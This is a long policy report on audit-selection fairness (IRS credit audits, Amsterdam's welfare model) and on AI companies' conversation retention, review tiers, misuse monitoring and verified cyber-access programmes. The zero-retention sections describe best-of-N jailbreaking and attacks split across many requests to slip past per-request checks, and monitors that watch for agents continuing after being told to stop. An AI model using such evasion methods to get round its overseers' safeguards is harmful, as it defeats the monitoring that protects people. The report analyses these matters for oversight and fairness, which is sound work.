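Changing the target reversed the gap. The largest sums came from people with high business incomes who hid enough to appear poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. Overclaimed credits more often involved children the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Auditors found this mistake on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Family structure probably explains part of the difference, since an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child even if they help support the child.

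The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so this is a simulation of its choices. But the simulated model for credit overclaims used largely the same information as the IRS and produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the real gap of 1.96.

Overclaiming is illegal and Black claimants did it more often, but this could justify only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed and by how much, the gap would have been 1.08 points, so nearly half of the actual gap came from something else. One likely cause is missing data. The IRS used birth records to check whether a child belonged to a claimant, and the father's details were missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

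Cost is a better defence of the credit model. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Switching to a model that predicts total underreporting would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost. That is a good argument for giving the agency more money, but an agency with a fixed budget might still prefer the credit model. Based on their averages, audits selected by the credit model would find about $180 of underreporting for each dollar of examiners' time, compared with about $30 for the other model. The $180 figure is probably too high, because it uses amounts found by thorough random audits, and a quick postal audit might miss some of them.

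The IRS could have narrowed the gap even without more money for business audits. When Elzayn and colleagues kept the share of business returns at its existing level, targeting total underreporting still selected fewer Black claimants than the IRS did.

### What the IRS changed

In a letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) wrote that the agency's internal research had broadly confirmed the findings, and he promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits. He also announced two pilots of new selection methods and a change in how the risk scores used information about where children live.

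TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the IRS division that handles EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, 53% fewer than the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

Cutting the number of audits reduces the harm but doesn't make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audit rates by 53% and changed nothing else, it would have audited about 1.4% of Black claimants and 0.5% of others. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to be audited.

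A fairer ratio would have to come from the new selection methods. The IRS began using a new scoring model in 2024. Of its two pilots, one started that August and looks for false business expenses on credit claimants' returns, as Elzayn and colleagues suggested. The other tests a machine-learning model as a possible replacement for the existing rules. But TIGTA found that the agency had set no targets for reducing the racial gap and had not decided how it would use the results. The IRS has since agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. It had already done a preliminary analysis of race under the new model, but said it was too early to report findings because most of the audits were still open.

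The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers who target poor and minority communities. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not verify that these preparers contributed to the gap. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers. Even if the IRS had audited only randomly chosen clients of those preparers, it would have audited Black claimants only about 1.4 times as often as others.

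The committee thought staffing was a more important cause. The IRS budget fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2021, and the agency lost more of the senior staff who handled complicated returns than of those who did EITC audits, so it did more of the audits it could still afford. The cuts have since resumed. CFO Brew reports that the agency lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026, and that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% in fiscal year 2025. If the agency again relies on cheap postal audits, the old pattern could return even with a better scoring model.

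### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, before putting it into general use. The model helped staff decide which applications for benefits to investigate. The five-year project cost the city hundreds of thousands of euros, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had fallen over a childcare-benefits scandal in which tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud and an algorithm played a leading role. Lighthouse had also found that a model in Rotterdam targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds and used information about people's clothing and fluency in Dutch.

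Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It also hired consultants and sought advice from a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others so that the model would learn a different pattern.

The city then tried the model on real applications, where it was still biased and no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. According to a commentator's blog post, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the original version unfairly singled out migrants and men, while the later one singled out Dutch nationals and women. If so, the correction may have overshot. Reweighting can make a model's errors more equal across groups in the past cases used to train it, but new applicants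 may differ from those cases, so the errors can still be unequal in use.

The city stopped the project after the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the decision to the autumn of 2024, though the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry says the system ended in September 2023. The decision was reasonable, because the model was biased and found no more fraud than caseworkers did. But caseworkers then went back to choosing which applications to investigate, and their choices may also have been biased. To compare the two fairly, the city would need to investigate a random sample of applications, then check which of the lawful and unlawful ones the model and the caseworkers would each have picked.

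Amsterdam's openness is also a useful precedent. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse's journalists wrote the tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. An AI company that refuses outside audits on privacy grounds could run auditors' tests in the same way, although the auditors would have to trust it to do so honestly.

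### Comparing how often checks find something

Without random checks, researchers often rely on the *outcome test*, which compares how often checks on each group find a violation. If a tax office finds violations in 30% of the northerners it examines and 50% of the southerners, it may be examining northerners on weaker evidence. The test is attractive because it needs only the agency's existing records and allows for groups breaking the rules at different rates.

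The outcome test's best-known flaw is that it compares average rates of violations, not how much suspicion it takes for inspectors to examine someone. Suppose an office examines everyone with at least a 25% chance of having broken the rules, wherever they live. In the north, it examines 900 people with a 25% chance and 100 with an 85% chance. In the south, it examines 500 of each. It will find violations in 31% of the northerners and 55% of the southerners. The outcome test would suggest bias against northerners, even though the office used the same threshold for everyone.

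The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the office lowers the threshold to 10% for northerners only, and examines 400 who each have a 10% chance of a violation and 600 who each have an 85% chance. It will find violations in 55% of them, the same rate as in the south, even though the 400 low-risk northerners would not have been examined if they had lived there.

Comparing people with the same level of risk avoids the problem. Elzayn and colleagues did this by comparing claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, which was possible only because the random audits showed how underreporting was distributed across each whole group. Overturn rates for different review tiers have the same weakness as the outcome test, because they also average over only the cases someone chose to check.

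The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. The IRS judges how well it selects returns by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that produce no additional revenue. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS counted an audit as resulting in a change when the taxpayer didn't reply or replied inadequately. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply.

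In a hypothetical example, the IRS audits 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 400 in each have made a mistake. If 10% of the innocent people in the first group and 30% in the second don't reply, the records will show violations in 46% of the first group's audits and 58% of the second's. An agency that trusted these figures would audit the second group more and then record even more failures to reply. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without the cases in which people didn't reply. The IRS agreed and said in January 2025 that it planned to start doing so that June.

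### How to audit review tiers

A platform could use random checks to find out whether its own tiers have different error rates. In the earlier worked example, the false positive rate was 0.4% for listed accounts and 1.84% for ordinary ones. An auditor who didn't know these rates would need a sample large enough to tell them apart. The usual approximation for the number of rule-following posts needed from each tier is

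n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the tiers are really the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.0184, n is about 835. The auditor would expect only three or four wrongful removals in the listed sample and about 15 in the other. The approximation is unreliable with such small counts, and a standard correction that imitates an exact test raises n to about 970.

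The auditor has to draw a few more posts than this, because some will turn out to break the rules. If 5% do, about 1,020 posts from each tier should contain 970 that don't. This is a small job for a company that makes millions of decisions a day. But smaller gaps require many more posts. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 1.2% would take nearly 43,000 rule-following posts per tier.

The auditor must draw the posts at random from everything each tier published, including posts that the platform later removed. A sample of only flagged or appealed posts would not give the false positive rate. Because some posts will be removed, the platform has to save a copy of each sampled post when it appears. The auditor should record the final outcome only after all reviews have finished and all time limits have passed. Taking one post per account stops a few prolific users from dominating the sample.

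The judges should not know which tier a post came from, whether the classifier flagged it, or what the platform did with it. Otherwise they might defer to the earlier decision or treat a famous person's post more leniently. Staff can hide account details, as in the test suggested earlier for Meta, and shuffle the tiers together. Judges must also be able to apply every exception in the specification, or they will repeat the original mistake with the teacher's photograph. It helps to ask judges afterwards to guess each post's tier, because guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding failed.

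Judges will also make mistakes. If they mistook 10% of violations for rule-following posts, they would count the platform's correct removals of most of those posts as wrongful. The measured rates in the worked example would then be about 0.8% and 2.3%, and ordinary users would seem to face 2.8 times the risk of wrongful removal instead of 4.6 times. Having two people judge each post independently, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem.

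A company with good records could compare wrongful removals between tiers with far fewer judgements by checking only removed posts. In the worked example, about 9% of the posts removed from listed accounts followed the rules, compared with 28% of those removed from ordinary accounts. By the same approximation, judging about 60 removed posts from each tier would be enough to tell these shares apart. The company could then calculate each tier's false positive rate by multiplying its share by the tier's total number of removals and dividing by the tier's estimated number of rule-following posts. The auditor would still need to sample posts that stayed online to find out whether listed users were getting away with more violations.

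## AI company rules on whose conversations people may read

A random audit works only if someone is allowed to read the sampled cases. Unlike most social media posts, conversations with a chatbot are private, and AI companies have promised some customers that their staff will never read them. The rules on what a company keeps and who may read it therefore limit how much human review each tier can get.

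OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish rules in some detail on whose conversations people may read, and both changed them in 2026. The rules show what the companies have committed to, but not how often anyone reads a conversation or how good the readers' judgement is.

### The rules by tier

The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's documentation for its API (the service through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) and its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and on Anthropic's *Covered Models* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A flag here is usually an automated alert that an account may be misusing a model, and clearing it means deciding that the activity was legitimate. The companies rarely say who decides, so the last two columns are partly inferred from who runs the monitoring and who can impose a penalty.

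| Tier and date of the rule | What the company keeps | Who may read it | Who sees a flag | Who can clear a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro (August–September 2026) | Chats; ZDR is not available | Contractors, for quality review | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Business (mid-2026) | Chats, for a period that qualifying customers can set | Authorised OpenAI staff, under certain conditions | OpenAI | OpenAI |
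| OpenAI API, default (November 2026) | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API with ZDR (August 2026) | Only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Nobody at OpenAI, except for those images | OpenAI, as a limited signal | OpenAI, with any evidence the customer shares |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing (November 2026) | The same images; the customer stores everything else | The customer's staff | The customer, in full; OpenAI sees the category and severity | OpenAI, with any evidence the customer shares |
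| Claude Free, Pro and Max (June–September 2026) | Chats | Reviewers, for quality review, if the user has switched this on | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable for businesses, and Mythos for approved partners (November 2026) | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days | A small approved group, for example after a flag | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable with temporary ZDR (November 2026) | No stored conversations | Nobody at Anthropic | Anthropic, from checks on each request | Anthropic |
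| Claude Fable with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (announced September 2026) | Recent traffic, which the customer can hold in its own cloud account | The customer's staff | The customer | The customer |

Axios reports in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* that OpenAI's zero data retention controls exclude all four of its consumer plans, including the paid ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, OpenAI trains its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but on businesses' data only if they agree. Usercentrics, a privacy software company, says in a guide that people at OpenAI review business data only under certain conditions.

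Even businesses need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and they are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Features such as fine-tuning, batch processing and stored files are not eligible for ZDR, so one customer can be in several tiers at once. Customers must also qualify for ZDR or a similar arrangement before OpenAI will store their data in Japan or Canada, but storage in the United States has no such requirement. Where a company keeps its data can therefore affect whether anyone at OpenAI may read its prompts.

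Similarly, Google's reviewers may read consumers' Gemini chats but need permission to read Workspace customers' content. Anthropic gives consumers more say than the other two companies do, because people read a consumer's chats for quality review only with that consumer's consent.

### Why Anthropic restricted zero retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), software still checks each request, but the company then discards it. The check can stop someone who openly asks for something dangerous, but it works less well against someone who spreads an attack over many requests. An OpenAI executive gave Axios and other reporters the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be innocent by itself.

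Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 works is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

A system that keeps a record of earlier requests could detect an attack after the first few dozen prompts. Without that record, it would process the 500 prompts as unrelated requests, nearly all of which it handled correctly.

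Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for *covered models*, its term for models whose capabilities make misuse more dangerous. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, which is open to everyone. The list now also includes versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept, but it moved businesses that had been using zero data retention (ZDR) closer to the treatment consumers already had.

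The rule came with limits on access. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance when software has flagged something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible organisations can also hold the encryption keys themselves and get audit logs of access to their data.

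Businesses wrongly flagged as attackers gained some protection, because a person could now read the conversation and see that the software had made a mistake. Many businesses still objected to this review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that companies in regulated industries would have had to tell all their customers that a new party would hold their data, and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see material such as privileged legal papers and drug-safety reports.

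Anthropic had expected the objections. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company called the decision a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI soon announced that it would not follow Anthropic.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI wanted to detect the same patterns without letting its staff read anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, describes a system called Private Safety Processing. For a ZDR customer it works like this:

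1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated checks assess that request on its own.
2. The prompt and the response go into storage that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems compare related interactions. They look for things like repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
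4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to enforce its rules against the customer.
6. The customer can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI some of the content.

In a second version, OpenAI stores the content but the customer holds the only keys to it. In both versions, OpenAI's staff cannot read a conversation even after the system has flagged it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires the company to report. OpenAI keeps those for a person to check, whatever the customer's tier.

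Software still scans everything, so customers get privacy only from OpenAI's employees, which is what most of these customers were asking for. But this makes the fifth step a weak point for anyone wrongly flagged. An employee who sees only "cyber, high severity" has little information that the software lacked, and so has almost no basis for overruling it. In the earlier formulas, c, the share of wrongful flags that a reviewer clears, would be close to zero unless the customer supplied the missing evidence.

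The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He says that in OpenAI's design the vendor holds the alert but the customer holds the case, so the work of investigating moves from the vendor to the customer. A bank with a security department can do that work, but a five-person company with ZDR may find it hard, particularly if it also deletes its own logs.

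OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of the rollout in September, and it seems to have delivered both. By late November, its documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option, included a setup guide, and cited an appendix of the white paper. It is unclear how many customers have adopted the option. It is unlikely to be popular with small customers, because they have to configure their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

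The same documentation shows that ZDR can be withdrawn. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it, for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It then has two alternatives:

- Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs, but people do not review it unless the law requires them to.
- Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

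Safety Retention is worse for privacy than the other arrangements, and OpenAI presumably has some reason to worry about the customers placed in it. But it is the only arrangement in which an OpenAI employee can routinely read a flagged conversation and see that it was harmless, so an innocent customer under suspicion might prefer it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates the announcement to 1 September. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important.

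With EFS, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic, which can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's own keys. The software looks for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sends any alerts directly to the customer, whose employees decide what to do, so no one at Anthropic has to look at the traffic.

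EFS gives customers more power than OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. With Private Safety Processing, a customer can prepare a defence, but OpenAI still receives a signal and decides whether to act. With EFS, the customer makes the first human judgement itself. Each part of EFS is optional, so large customers can in effect choose how closely they are overseen. For example, a customer could hold its own data and still have Anthropic's reviewers check flags.

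EFS costs nothing apart from cloud storage, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. For a small firm, staffing could easily cost more than storage. Correct alerts will do no good if nobody reads them, though wrongful ones may then do no harm.

Anthropic aimed to make EFS broadly available in the autumn of 2026, but in November it still described a phased rollout. Organisations can request EFS through an online form, but completing it does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page.

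In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not Mythos, with ZDR for their internal business applications. Anthropic says ZDR affects only data storage and review. Its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse.

Anthropic said publicly in August that retaining conversations was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests, but then temporarily waived the requirement for some of the customers who had complained. Perhaps it judged that established banks and hospitals were unlikely to launch such attacks, although stolen accounts at those companies were one of its reasons for monitoring. While the waiver lasts, Anthropic also has no stored conversation to consult if one of these customers disputes a flag.

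### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

While business customers were negotiating over who might read their data, consumers learned from a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The work was codenamed Project Lily. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors cannot see usernames, but may see a summary above the prompt of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This summary sometimes reveals what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they live.

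OpenAI says it first removes personal information with Privacy Filter, a model it released in April 2026 to find and mask identifying details in text. The company acknowledges that the filter can make mistakes, miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A conversation about a rare illness in a small town might identify the user even without a name or an address.

404 Media asked OpenAI to show where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before the article came out, but later pointed to a help page. This could become a legal problem in Europe. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On that reading, OpenAI would still have to tell users in advance even if it removed usernames.

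Project Lily is quality review, so it doesn't protect the people whose chats are read from wrongful flags. A contractor might see that ChatGPT refused a harmless question and rate the refusal poorly. That could help OpenAI train a better model, but the person who asked would still have no answer, and the contractor has no evident power to lift a penalty on an account. Consumers can therefore have more people reading their conversations than a bank does, yet have nobody checking whether the system has treated them wrongly.

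As with Google's review of Gemini chats, the extra reading may still help consumers as a group by showing OpenAI which failures to fix.

### Who can clear a wrongful flag

In announcing EFS, Anthropic wrote that a person who reviews a flag still adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives." Clearing false positives matters because serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people.

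In an invented example, 100 of a million accounts are misusing the model. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 accounts, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If reviewers check every flag and recognise 90% of the wrongful ones, about 100 innocent accounts remain under suspicion. If they check only a fifth of the flags and recognise 80% of the wrongful ones, about 840 remain.

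Large customers have an advantage because their reviewers know things that an AI company's reviewers cannot. Suppose a security engineer at a bank spends a week using Claude to look for weaknesses in the bank's own network, which looks like preparation for an attack. With EFS, the alert goes to the bank's security team, which commissioned the work and can dismiss the alert in minutes. Now suppose a freelance tester does the same job for a local shop, using an ordinary subscription. If Anthropic's software flags the freelancer, a reviewer at Anthropic may be able to read the conversation but has no easy way to find out whether the shop's owner gave permission.

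Businesses do not necessarily suffer fewer wrongful decisions than consumers, partly because EFS deals only with alerts about patterns of use. It does not change how the model behaves, so if a real-time classifier blocks a harmless question, the bank's engineer and the freelancer get the same refusal, and neither has a colleague who can lift it. For most users, wrongful refusals are probably much more common than wrongful investigations.

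Consumers may also get a fair amount of protective review, because AI companies keep their chats and an employee can read a flagged one in full. A small business on ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) has given up that possibility. It may also have no security staff to do the review itself, so it could be worse off than either a consumer or a bank.

The customer and the user are also different parties. An employee whose employer receives the alert may have more to lose than a consumer flagged by a distant company, since the employer can discipline or dismiss them. The bank's reviewers protect the bank from a wrongful penalty, but they are investigating their own colleague. They might also be too lenient, for example if a senior manager is misusing the model, while an outside reviewer would have less reason to overlook the misuse.

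The documents therefore support a narrower conclusion about flags for suspicious patterns of use. A large customer with EFS can have these flags checked by people who have the full context and an interest in getting the answer right. Consumers have to rely on the company to assign a reviewer, who will usually know less about the situation.

### The case for privacy

The strongest reason for letting large customers review their own flags is that it protects the people described in their prompts. A hospital's prompts contain its patients' records, and a law firm's contain its clients' secrets. Those patients and clients never agreed to let an AI company's staff read about them. When a hospital insists on zero data retention (ZDR), it is mostly protecting people with less power than itself. Giving Anthropic or OpenAI access for the sake of equal treatment would hurt those people without helping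 consumers.

Human reviewers also pose a risk because they can leak what they read or recognise someone they know. This will happen less often if they open fewer conversations. If a company cannot open conversations at all, its customers don't need to trust it to keep them private.

But consumers also care about privacy. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, and over a third their personal finances. If AI companies decided protection by sensitivity alone, many of these conversations would qualify for the same protection as a bank's conversations.

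Individual users don't get the same treatment, for practical reasons. An approved business has signed a contract, has a reputation to lose and has accepted responsibility for its users. An AI company knows much less about someone who signed up with an email address. The EFS model also doesn't work for individuals, because the customer and the suspect are the same person. Sending the alert to a lone attacker would only let them know they had been noticed.

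Companies could still extend some of the protection to individual users. OpenAI lets ZDR customers decide whether to share content to contest a penalty. Individuals could make the same choice, and could add context that a reviewer lacks, such as a contract showing that a security test was authorised. They would give up little privacy because they would choose what to send, though the company's reviewers would have to spend time on what they sent.

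More privacy for everyone would not by itself make protective review more equal. In November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few business customers. According to Faisal, it keeps prompts and responses encrypted even while the model processes them, inside isolated hardware that outsiders can verify. The OpenAI employee leading the project called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone." If Private Inference were extended to consumers, OpenAI's staff could no longer read their flagged conversations. Banks would still have their own staff to review conversations, while most consumers would have only software reviewing theirs.

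### Missing error rates

None of these documents gives a false positive rate, an overturn rate or an average time to a decision for any tier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a bank's own reviewers clear more wrongful flags than Anthropic's do, or how long a flagged consumer waits for a decision.

The companies may not know when their software wrongly flags these customers. Under EFS, Anthropic would learn that it had wrongly flagged a bank only if the bank told it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI cannot read the flagged content and hears about mistakes mainly from customers who appeal. This is the selective labels problem again, but here it affects the tier with the most resources. Over time it could reverse part of that tier's advantage, because the companies can correct their classifiers with examples from consumers' conversations but not with examples they never see. A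 kind of false alarm that occurs only in hospitals might persist for years while each hospital dismisses it separately.

Customers could fix much of this by reporting totals. A bank could tell Anthropic each month how many alerts it received, how many it judged false and how long its reviews took, without revealing any conversation. Anthropic could publish the combined figures beside the same figures for consumers. To estimate how often each tier's misuse goes unnoticed, someone would also have to check conversations that the software had not flagged. Under Private Retention, OpenAI already keeps a sample of some customers' requests so that software can review them for safety. If it draws that sample at random, a customer's own staff could judge a few hundred of the conversations and return only the counts. Amsterdam's officials did something similar when they ran journalists' tests on welfare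 records that the journalists could not see.

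## Verified access, rerouting and escalation in AI products

Some tiers change what a model will do for a user as well as who may read the conversation. The differences are largest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. A classifier can't distinguish the two from the request alone, so the model has to help both or refuse both.

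A verified access programme gives the company more information about who is asking. Suppose 2% of the people who ask for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) are attackers and the rest are defenders. If an identity check stops 95% of attackers and passes 80% of defenders, only about one in 800 of those who pass is an attacker, so the company can safely refuse them much less often. But the fifth of defenders who fail the check will be refused repeatedly, whereas a classifier's mistakes would have been spread over everyone.

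### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. By May it had three access levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts at each level. Given a request for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, the default GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined and offered safer help, such as a program to check for affected versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but then declined to run the exploit against a live target. The most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, carried out the attack on a test service.

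In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the separate filters that screen requests to the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

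An authorised tester doing this kind of work would therefore have gained almost nothing from Blue. The comparison is a little unfair to Blue, because OpenAI chose requests that only Red was meant to handle. OpenAI did not publish completion rates for malware analysis and code review, the tasks Blue is meant for, so the benefit to most verified users is unknown.

Blue has since become less useful in another way. According to OpenAI's current guide, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. In August, OpenAI announced that approved individuals could get both tiers. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. A verified independent researcher therefore has to choose between the newest general models and fewer refusals,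 while a company with Red can have both.

### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic initially restricted access more sharply. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. An OpenAI researcher told reporters at the time that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. By June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, more than 200 companies and governments had Mythos. Everyone else got the more restricted Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also competed on access to models.

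Anthropic opened Mythos much more widely in October, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. All three include recent Mythos models, but their safeguards allow different kinds of work. Even individuals on paid plans can apply for the lowest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
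| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, and to GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Allows malware analysis, incident response and checking of suspected flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also allows authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
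| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also allows tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Verified users usually accept more monitoring in return. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme except organisations that already have an exemption.

### Who can pass verification

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult on a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. These requirements are modest for most professionals, but the higher tiers are much harder for small firms to qualify for.

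The freelance tester from the last section looks for weaknesses in a local shop's network. This is penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, and Anthropic offers access for it only to organisations. If the freelancer registered a company, the company would need proof in its own name to qualify for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A firm with no such proof must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers, advertise its services publicly, and show a recent test report or something similar. A one-person firm can't meet the two-tester requirement, however good its owner is. The freelancer would also need a second approval to work on a client's systems, while a bank's own team doesn't need one to test the bank's network.

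There are good reasons for most of this. Anyone can register a company and call it a security firm, but a year's trading history is hard to fake quickly. Still, the local shop probably has no security staff and depends on people like the freelancer. If such freelancers can't get the better tools, small businesses will be less well protected than large ones.

Both companies have tried to reach smaller defenders. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to security teams, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, volunteer software maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised access. But the programme's best-known members are large. Of the 17 participants listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or other big financial firms.

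Access can also depend on where an organisation is based. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic weighs an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, so a foreign firm could be rejected because of its government's powers rather than its own conduct. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Existing members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for selected partners, move to Specialized Access without a new approval for current models.

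Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. In an earlier version of its guidance, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

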